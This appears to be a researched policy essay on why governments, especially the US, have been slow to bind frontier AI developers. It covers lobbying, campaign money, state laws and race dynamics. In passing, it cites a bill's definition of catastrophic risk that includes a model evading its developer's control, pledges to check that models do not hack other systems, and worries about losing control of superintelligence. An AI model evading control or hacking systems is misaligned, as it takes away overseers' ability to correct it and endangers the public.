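# Why governments have been slow to regulate advanced AI, and whether regulation needs public understanding

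## What counts as government inaction on advanced AI

Advanced AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors. Unlike software built for one job, such as reading X-rays, a general-purpose system can write text and computer code, answer questions and, increasingly, operate other programs for a user. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, build the leading systems, which are usually called frontier models. American lawmakers mostly define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, commonly with a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Transformative AI is a broader and more speculative idea, meaning AI that would change the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Some people want rules for frontier models because they expect transformative AI soon, and others because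 of what current systems can already do.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, defines fairly exactly the gravest risks that people want regulated. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes materially to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model could do so by helping someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, or by evading the control of its developer or user. It could also act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would count as murder, extortion or theft. But much of the demand for regulation concerns other harms. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation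 In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists data centres' use of energy and water, lost jobs and civil rights alongside the safety of frontier models. A government can act on some of these issues while doing nothing about others.

### The definition, and four things close to it

Inaction is the absence of binding, enforceable rules aimed at a stated risk, even if a government has given speeches, held summits or obtained voluntary pledges. A rule is binding if a company that ignores it breaks the law. It is enforceable if some authority can detect violations and fine or stop the company. The words "aimed at a stated risk" matter most in practice, because every country already has laws on fraud, privacy and negligence that apply to some uses of AI, and without those words no government would count as inactive.

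Deliberate restraint is a reason for inaction, where officials have considered a rule and decided against it. Delay occurs when the legislature has passed a rule but then moves the date on which it starts to apply. Under weak enforcement, the rule is in force but the responsible authority lets breaches pass. Symbolic action is visible official activity that places no duty on any developer. For example, on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. His announcement days later set up a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, 2026), which may act later, but the announcement itself placed no duty on any company.

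This definition counts only binding rules, because a company can leave a voluntary arrangement when the results become inconvenient, which is when the arrangement is most needed. The definition can therefore miss real effects, since a pledge that companies keep may protect people better than a statute that nobody enforces. The American testing agreements show how useful voluntary arrangements can be. NIST (2026), the federal standards institute, described in May how developers frequently give its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that government evaluators can see what the systems are capable of. Officials learn things this way that few disclosure laws would require companies to reveal. A verdict of inaction therefore leaves open how much useful work is going on without binding rules.

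### A ladder of official responses

Official responses to a risk can be ranked in five levels by how much control they take away from the company.

1. Statement: officials describe the risk or publish principles.
2. Voluntary pledge: companies promise certain conduct, and pay no legal penalty if they break the promise.
3. Disclosure duty: the law makes companies publish their safety plans or report incidents, but leaves the content of the plans largely to them.
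4. Mandatory testing or audit: companies must have their models or their safety work examined, whether by their own staff under legal standards or by outsiders.
5. Licence or halt: an authority can withhold permission, or stop a model's development or use.

A government that reaches the third rung of the ladder no longer counts as inactive. This is a low bar, since a developer can fully disclose a danger and still release the model. The table shows where the main jurisdictions stand on the ladder as of December 2026 for the catastrophic risks described above.

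| Jurisdiction | Highest rung | Main instrument |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Voluntary pledge | White House Accord; CAISI testing agreements |
| California, New York, Illinois | Disclosure duty (New York's applies from January 2027) | SB 53; RAISE Act; SB 315 |
| European Union | Mandatory testing, with a power to halt | AI Act |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary pledge | Testing by agreement with the AI Security Institute |
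| China | Statement on loss of control; close to a licence for what public chatbots put out | Safety governance framework; 2023 measures on generative AI |

### Washington's pledges

The US federal government has no statute on frontier AI, but it has a growing number of voluntary arrangements. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called a marked change from his largely hands-off approach. But the order only encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" access to models before release, and it disclaims any intent to create a mandatory licensing or preclearance regime.

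Officials then spent two months on a framework for reviewing models. Forlini (2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had no plans to publish it and that companies could choose whether to take part. According to Fortune (2026), the thresholds and the list of trusted partners are not public either, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, through a benchmarking process that may be classified. Secrecy may be sensible where the tests concern cyber weapons, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a company took part or what happened if its model did badly.

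The most prominent of these arrangements is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It has four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses it too. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that faults are fixed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the Accord adds no regulatory requirements; it was described as "morally binding". Business Standard noted that it also does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, so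 two companies could both honour it but undergo very different assessments.

Some of the promises have since been given deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The commitment on the board committees' first review is weaker, since the companies "will aim to" hold it by the end of January. A company that misses any of these dates faces only embarrassment. The signatories did leave open the possibility of binding rules. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces a passage in which they say that, as the technology develops,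 "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

### Statutes in the states, and the attempts to override them

Binding American rules come from the states. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose transparency and incident-reporting requirements on frontier developers. The transparency requirement is chiefly that a company must publish a document explaining how it manages the gravest risks. Trahan's office counts Illinois's SB 315 as a closely related statute. All three are third-rung laws, but for the companies concerned they are close to national law, since a safety plan published for California can be read everywhere.

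Whether it survives depends on pre-emption, the doctrine by which federal law displaces state law. Attempts at pre-emption have so far fared poorly in Congress. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The moratorium would have removed state rules without adding federal ones. Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and cut states with "onerous" ones off from certain federal broadband money. The White House released a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy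 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) pointed out that none of these is a statute.

Pressure can weaken or stop state AI laws even without federal pre-emption. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a law based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the new law drops many important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, the White House intervened before a bill had passed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, had proposed requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and his bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought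 it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### What the midterms changed

The elections of 3 November 2026 have not yet changed any federal law, but they gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. After a campaign in which AI mattered a lot to many voters, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trump can still veto bills, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. A law on frontier AI therefore needs either his signature or the votes of many Republicans.

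The most likely vehicle for federal regulation is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would move the federal government directly from the second rung to the fifth. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements and undergo an annual compliance audit. Those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, provisionally for 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. Penalties for breaking such an order would reach $10 million per violation per day.

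LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative tracking record, shows that the bill went to committee on the day it was introduced and had gone no further by early September. Like every pending bill, it lapses when the current Congress ends, so its sponsors must start again. They also have to settle a dispute over state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the same two members put forward a draft in June that would pre-empt state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill would bar states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting obligations on developers. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter rules and override only weaker ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of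 the month, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

Both sides of that dispute accept that AI needs more oversight. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group of technology companies, told a panel on 1 December that firms need one standard they can follow in all 50 states, and that conflicting standards hurt small businesses most. Fiefia responded to the idea of a temporary freeze on state laws by saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Fiefia's argument is stronger while there is no federal duty, because a freeze on state laws would only remove rules. Schruers's concern about conflicting standards becomes more persuasive once Congress has imposed audits and a power to halt.

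Other members of Congress want to go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu plans a bill that would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. Crowell & Moring expects many such proposals but declines to predict which can pass under divided government. The states may well act sooner, and Fiefia is among the state legislators planning to try again.

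### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union is the first hard case for the definition, because critics call it both the world's heaviest regulator of AI and a regulator in retreat. On catastrophic risk, it is plainly acting. Its AI Act of 2024 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, protect them against theft, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and, as a last resort, have a model restricted or withdrawn.

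The retreat concerns a different part of the same Act, the "high-risk" duties. These cover AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at school, and AI built into products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the start date for the first group from August 2026 to December 2027, and for the second from August 2027 to August 2028. This counts as delay because the rules exist and have a date, but it would become inaction if the EU kept moving the date. There is little evidence yet of how well the frontier duties will be enforced, because the enforcement powers are only four months old.

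Britain's government promised in July 2024 to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a frontier AI bill in Parliament since. Its AI Security Institute examines frontier models with the developers' consent and has more technical staff for this work than most states have. Britain still counts as inactive under this definition, and it is a useful case because its government can hardly claim that it knows too little about the systems to regulate them.

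A definition of government inaction has to specify the risk, because a government can regulate one risk strictly and do little about another. China is an example. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities, which in practice works much like a licence. These requirements mainly target the system's output, especially political content. On loss of control, Chinese bodies have published a safety governance framework that discusses the danger but is not binding.

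### A government that openly declines

The US administration is the second hard case. In the opening lines of the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump attributes American leadership partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation." Someone who agrees with him will object to the word "inaction" because, in their view, the government considered the matter and made a deliberate policy choice.

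The legal position of a developer, and of anyone its model might harm, is the same whether officials decided against a rule or never got round to one. Inaction describes the state of the law, and in that sense the US federal government is inactive on catastrophic risk. The word implies no blame, since inaction is the right course if regulation would do more harm than good.

Lack of time or expertise is a poor explanation for a refusal to regulate that the president announces with pride. His reasons, or the interests behind them, must explain more of it. "Restraint" is also too mild a word for the federal record as a whole. Although inactive in making its own rules, the administration has fought those of the states, lobbying against a bill in Utah and suing Colorado. It has also intervened directly with AI companies, issuing an order against two Anthropic models in June 2026.

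### The candidate explanations

Several explanations compete for why so few governments have climbed past the second rung, and more than one may hold in the same country.

- The companies that would bear the cost of rules are few, rich and well connected, while the people who would benefit are many and scattered.
- Governments fear that if they bind their own developers, a rival state will take the lead.
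- Officials know far less about the systems than the companies do, and lack the staff to write good rules or to check that anyone obeys them.
- The risks are uncertain enough in size and timing that waiting to learn more can look like the prudent course.
- AI competes with every other issue for political attention, and rarely holds it for as long as a legislature needs to finish a law.

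## Company influence and the uneven spread of costs and benefits

A rule that would benefit most people can fail simply because each person who would lose from it has far more at stake than each person who would gain. Economists and political scientists have long made this argument, which does not assume that officials are corrupt or voters ignorant. The same argument can be made about frontier AI regulation.

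1. A binding rule would impose large costs on a handful of companies.
2. Its benefits, mainly a lower risk of disaster, would be spread thinly over everyone.
3. A small group whose members each have a lot to lose organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little to gain.
4. Officials respond to people who organise, because those people bring money, information and pressure.
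5. So officials block the rule, or soften it until the companies can live with it.

The claim about organising comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest often fail to pursue it together. A safer technology protects everyone, including those who did nothing to make it safer, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. In a small group, one member may have enough at stake to act alone.

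Some invented figures illustrate how large the difference can be. Suppose a safety rule would cost ten firms $1 billion each and be worth $50 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $15 billion and the firms would lose $10 billion, for a net gain of $5 billion. Suppose also that a $100 million campaign would win the dispute for whichever side paid for it, and that each dollar shifts the odds equally. A firm that contributes $10 million improves its chance of keeping $1 billion by ten percentage points, which is worth $100 million to it. A citizen who gives $20 improves the chance of gaining $50 by one in five million, which is worth a thousandth of a cent. A single firm could pay for the whole campaign and still come out $900 million ahead.

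American agencies value a life at somewhat over $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, $50 a person for protection against a catastrophe corresponds to cutting everyone's risk of death by roughly one in 200,000, or saving about 1,500 lives. People who think the danger is far greater have far more to gain, and some of them do campaign.

### Where AI rules fall in Wilson's table

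In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson used this reasoning to classify policies by whether a few people or many bear the costs, and whether a few or many receive the benefits. He expected a different kind of politics in each of the four cases. The AI examples below are not Wilson's.

| | Few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Few people pay | Interest-group politics: copyright rules that set AI companies against publishers | Entrepreneurial politics: safety duties for frontier developers |
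| Many people pay | Client politics: tax breaks for data centres | Majoritarian politics: safety research paid for out of general taxes |

Safety duties for frontier developers belong in the top right. Wilson thought such laws were possible, since Congress had passed strict laws on car safety and pollution over the objections of powerful industries. But he thought they needed a "policy entrepreneur", a politician or campaigner who makes the scattered benefit vivid to the public, often with the help of a scandal. If he was right, opponents of regulation have good reason to target individual politicians.

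Who bears the harms of AI can also depend on the issue. A data centre's noise and demand for power affect its neighbours, who can meet, complain and vote. In November 2026, forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The risk that a model escapes human control is not concentrated on any one community.

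Olson's argument also doesn't easily explain opposition to rules that cost companies little. Publishing a safety plan costs a frontier developer very little, yet investors in AI spent millions to defeat the legislator who wrote New York's disclosure law. Their spending makes sense mainly if they feared what might follow the law, such as stricter duties or a different law in every state.

### Lobbying, capture and structural power

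People often use "company influence" to cover lobbying, capture and structural power, which require different evidence and remedies. Lobbying is an attempt to persuade officials, and in Washington much of it leaves a public record.

Capture is the outcome in which regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the public. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler concluded that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He argued that established firms use the state to keep competitors out. Capture need not involve bribery. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) point to the industry's greater expertise, the movement of people between agencies and companies, and firms' power over what gets discussed at all. An industry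 that prefers no rules can also capture a government by keeping it inactive.

Structural power requires no action by the companies, so a ban on campaign donations would not reduce it. Charles Lindblom, a political scientist, argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that governments depend on business for investment, jobs and growth, so officials who want to stay in office avoid policies that might frighten investors. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, made this dependence explicit in November 2025 when he warned that a "reversal" of AI investment could cause a recession (Weigel, 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

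Claims about structural power are hard to test because lobbying registers don't record it. One rough test is whether places that depend heavily on AI companies regulate them less. California doesn't fit Lindblom's argument well, since it has more of the leading companies than any other state and was also among the first to pass a law on frontier models. It may be able to regulate them without driving them away because its engineers and investors are hard to move.

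### What the lobbying figures show

In 2025, 774 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI, more than five times as many as in 2020, according to a count by the research group OpenSecrets in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying, AI Is Now a Major*. Most do not build frontier models, and many are hospitals, insurers, banks and weapons makers with their own interests in federal policy.

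Frontier developers have increased their lobbying spending from almost nothing. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the same quarter of 2026, three companies reported record spending: Anthropic $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, $2.15 million. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts the combined total at about $7.5 million, although the three filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to different accounting definitions, because Nvidia uses one from the tax code and the other two use one from the lobbying law. Older technology companies still spend as much or more. Google regularly spends over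 $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

These totals are weak evidence of which side a company is on. Anthropic favours stricter rules, yet it spent $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, more than OpenAI's $2.22 million. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a filing can name a bill without showing whether the company supported it, and that spending does not prove that lobbying changed a decision. Companies also lobby for reasons other than avoiding regulation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the lobbying campaign was as much about winning government support for the industry as about deterring rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in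 DC* (2026).

The recent surge in lobbying spending also cannot have caused inaction that began before it. Congress passed no law on frontier models in 2023 either, when Anthropic's lobbying was negligible. But other technology companies were already lobbying then, with Meta and Amazon each spending over $4 million a quarter across all issues.

### Campaign money

Campaign spending is larger and easier to connect with a position on regulation. Most of it passes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the main group on the industry's side, launched in August 2025. It received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and $100 million linked to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I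 got crushed'* (2026). The group wants one federal framework instead of state rules. Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to fight state regulation, according to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025).

A rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Anthropic provided half of the $80 million that the network's affiliate Public First Action had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic gave money to the network's nonprofit arm on the condition that it not be spent on elections, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

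Public First counts more than $63 million of its own spending on the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit. Under Olson's argument, we would expect a far more lopsided contest. Both sides had money in these elections, contrary to what Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO: "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But the scattered public did not organise itself. A frontier AI developer with its own convictions and interests paid for much of the campaign on the public's behalf, so the public's side depends on that one company's view of good regulation.

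Most of the advertisements are about subjects other than AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's network backed both Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, and Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas. One campaign praised McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another called Gober a "MAGA warrior". Such spending makes more sense as a way to earn future legislators' gratitude, or to frighten other legislators, than as an attempt to change voters' minds about AI.

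### Results where the money went

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 of them had won, with two races still uncalled, when NDTV Profit reported the results. Public First backed 17, and 10 won. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, which makes its record less impressive. A few days before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

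Individual races are more informative. The table draws on Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, and reports by the Los Angeles Times and NDTV Profit.

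| Race | Money from AI groups | Result | What else was going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Over $8m against Alex Bores; more than twice that for him | Bores lost, 35% to 39% | His opponent had the governor's endorsement and at least $10m from Michael Bloomberg |
| Montana 1st district | $877,000 in primary ads for Aaron Flint | Flint won the primary by 30 points and lost in November | Trump endorsed him; a pro-regulation group spent over $1m against him |
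| North Carolina, Democratic primary | Over $1.6m for Valerie Foushee from Public First | Foushee won narrowly | She already held the seat |
| Florida 25th district | Over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz in the primaries | Moskowitz won in November | Already in Congress, in a good year for Democrats |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8m for Darline Graham | Graham lost | Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024 |

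Money seems to matter most in primaries, where few people vote and candidates are little known. Flint's opponent, Al Olszewski, said no grassroots candidate could compete with such sums. But Trump's endorsement would have helped Flint anyway, and Flint lost in November despite the advertising.

The Bores race accounted for $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries, according to Sledge. Bores had written New York's RAISE Act, and the attack on him looks like an attempt to make an example of one policy entrepreneur. The cryptocurrency industry had done the same in 2024, when its super PAC spent over $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. It is hard to say whether the attack on Bores worked. He was never the favourite, and Weigel thought the industry's hostility had raised his profile. His opponent, Micah Lasher, used his victory speech to disown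 both AI companies. Brockman then withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Brown won a Senate race in Ohio this November.

Winning candidates also may not do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who later supported state regulation of AI. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than AI industry money. This fits the view that businesses have less power over issues the public follows closely.

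However, blocking a law takes far fewer allies in government than passing one. An AI bill must pass the House, get 60 votes in the Senate, and then get past the president, while opponents need to stop it at only one of these stages. Forty-one senators who side with the industry can block a bill even if the candidates it backs lose every contested race. So the two networks could have unequal influence even if they spent the same amount.

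### Expert advice and draft text

Companies also influence rules by telling officials what is technically possible. When House Democrats set up a commission on AI in December 2025, they said it would develop expertise "in partnership" with AI companies and others, according to Gold. Working with companies is a reasonable way to learn about a new technology, but it also lets them influence early on how Congress understands the problem.

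Much of the expert literature also has some industry support. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) argue for more consistent rules across countries. Google's philanthropic arm paid for the work, and two Microsoft employees sat on its advisory group. The paper discloses both facts, and many people with no stake in Google also want consistent rules. Showing that industry support distorts the literature would require stronger evidence, such as a pattern of experts' conclusions varying with who pays them.

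Documents sometimes show companies' influence over the text of a law. In 2023 Billy Perrigo of *Time* magazine obtained a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials the year before, while the AI Act was in draft. OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as its own should not count as "high-risk" just because someone might use them in risky ways. The version that the European Parliament later approved left out the wording OpenAI had objected to. Meanwhile, the company's head was publicly calling for global regulation of AI. The final Act still placed safety duties on developers of the most capable models, so the companies may not have got everything they wanted.

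### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 California came close to enacting a much more demanding law than the ones American states have now. Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more, keep the ability to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who didn't comply. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and some academics. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

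Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He began his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The veto could therefore have resulted from lobbying, structural power, or an honest disagreement about how to write the law.

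Exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which kept the disclosure duty but dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement. SB 53 also selects models by the scale of their training, so that feature cannot have been his decisive objection to the earlier bill. The main difference is that SB 53 requires much less of the companies, which fits the prediction that officials soften costly rules. But an expert group that Newsom convened after the veto also emphasized transparency, so he may have been following its advice. Voters have since elected Wiener to Congress, with Public First's help.

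### The industry's defeat over pre-emption

The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws almost unanimously, even though federal pre-emption should have been easier for the companies to win. A law that frees a few developers from state rules while slightly burdening everyone else looks like Wilson's client politics, in which the beneficiaries usually get their way quietly. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm later urged Congress to adopt the White House's framework for overriding state laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's*.

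One reason is that the people who stood to lose from this proposal were organised. State legislators and attorneys general would have lost powers, and forty attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress opposing the moratorium. The industry was also divided. OpenAI wanted only federal regulation, while Anthropic supported state laws such as New York's and California's.

The companies then got some of what they wanted from Trump's executive order against state AI laws. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) describes large gifts from the industry to Trump's inauguration and claims that they brought clear "returns" in policy. But Trump had promised lighter regulation of AI before he won the election, so gifts made afterwards cannot have bought that promise, though they may have bought access.

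Kak makes the broader claim in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) that Washington relies on soft signals rather than enforceable rules because of the lobbying offensive. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, describes the same situation as letters to single companies instead of rules for everyone. One such decision badly hurt Anthropic in June 2026, so the current system is probably not the one the industry would have chosen if its lobbying had secured the system it wanted.

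### When companies ask for rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for or backed regulation in 2026, which seems to count against the argument that companies block it.

Companies may seek regulation for their own benefit, as Stigler argued. A rule may burden smaller competitors, replace fifty state laws with one, or offer protection from lawsuits. California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, shows how such protection could work. In its original form, private bodies approved by the attorney general would have certified developers' safety practices, and a certified developer would have had a defence in lawsuits over injuries. The benefit to the public would have depended on how strict those bodies were, and they would have been competing for developers' business.

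A company may also support regulation because it believes its technology is dangerous and caution is expensive if competitors can ignore it. Sincere concern and commercial advantage can lead a company to make the same public statements. If opposing rules counts as capturing the government, and supporting them counts as capturing their content, then nothing a company does could be evidence against the claim of capture.

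Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws a different lesson from Stigler and Olson. He expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and would rather rely on general law, such as liability for harm, than on new statutes for each technology. This is a serious argument against a badly written AI law. But lawsuits mostly follow injuries, which is too late for the gravest risks, and companies can lobby for government inaction as well as over the content of a statute.

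Better evidence would come from the text of the rules and from what companies do in private. A rule is suspect if it only requires what its corporate supporters already do, or if only the largest firms can afford its fixed costs. The FRONTIER Act looks fairly good on fixed costs because its heaviest duties do not apply to smaller developers, but the industry has long sought the limits it places on new state rules. Letters and proposed amendments would show whether a company asked legislators for the same things it asked for in public, but lobbying filings do not include them.

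If Trahan reintroduces the bill in the new Congress with her exemption for stricter state rules, companies' responses may show more clearly whether they mainly want sound regulation or relief from the states. Those that mainly want relief will lose interest in that version, while the others will still have reason to support it.

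## Rivalry between states

Governments might hesitate to restrain AI companies even if no company lobbied them. A state that slows its own developers bears the disadvantages alone, while other countries share the added safety. A rival that does not slow its developers may also take the lead. If every government reasons this way, none acts, even though all might prefer that everyone be careful.

### Two games

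Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, makes this argument more precise. Suppose two states each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs in the table are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
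| State A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If state B holds back, state A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each state would gain by breaking its promise.

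If winning the race could bring disaster, because the winner might lose control of what it has built, the payoffs change. In this version, the lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same. If B restrains, A now gets 3 by restraining and only 2 by racing, so neither state has a reason to abandon mutual restraint. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a hare. Mutual racing is also stable, because a state still does worse by restraining if its rival races. With these payoffs, restraint has the higher expected payoff only if a state thinks the other is more likely than not to restrain.

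Even a modest chance of disaster can change which game the states are playing. Suppose winning alone is worth 4 if it goes well and −6 if it ends in disaster. With a 5% chance of disaster, the average payoff is 3.5 and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20% chance, the average falls to 2 and the game is a stag hunt. The change comes at 10%. Two officials can therefore agree about China's intentions and still disagree about whether restraint makes sense, partly because they disagree about which game the states are playing.

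Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, describes the prize in the US-China competition as a superintelligence that would give the winner an advantage no rival could match. Someone who expects to control such a system will see the competition as a prisoner's dilemma. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If he is right, winning the competition is worth much less. Trump had called the technology "almost completely good" a few days earlier, which suggests that he thinks the competition is worth winning.

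### Losing a race and losing business

In military and strategic rivalry, a state fears that another state will gain better weapons, intelligence or cyber capabilities. At the frontier of AI, this mainly concerns the US and China. In regulatory competition, a state fears that firms, investment and skilled people will go wherever the rules are lighter, so an ally can be as much of a threat as an enemy.

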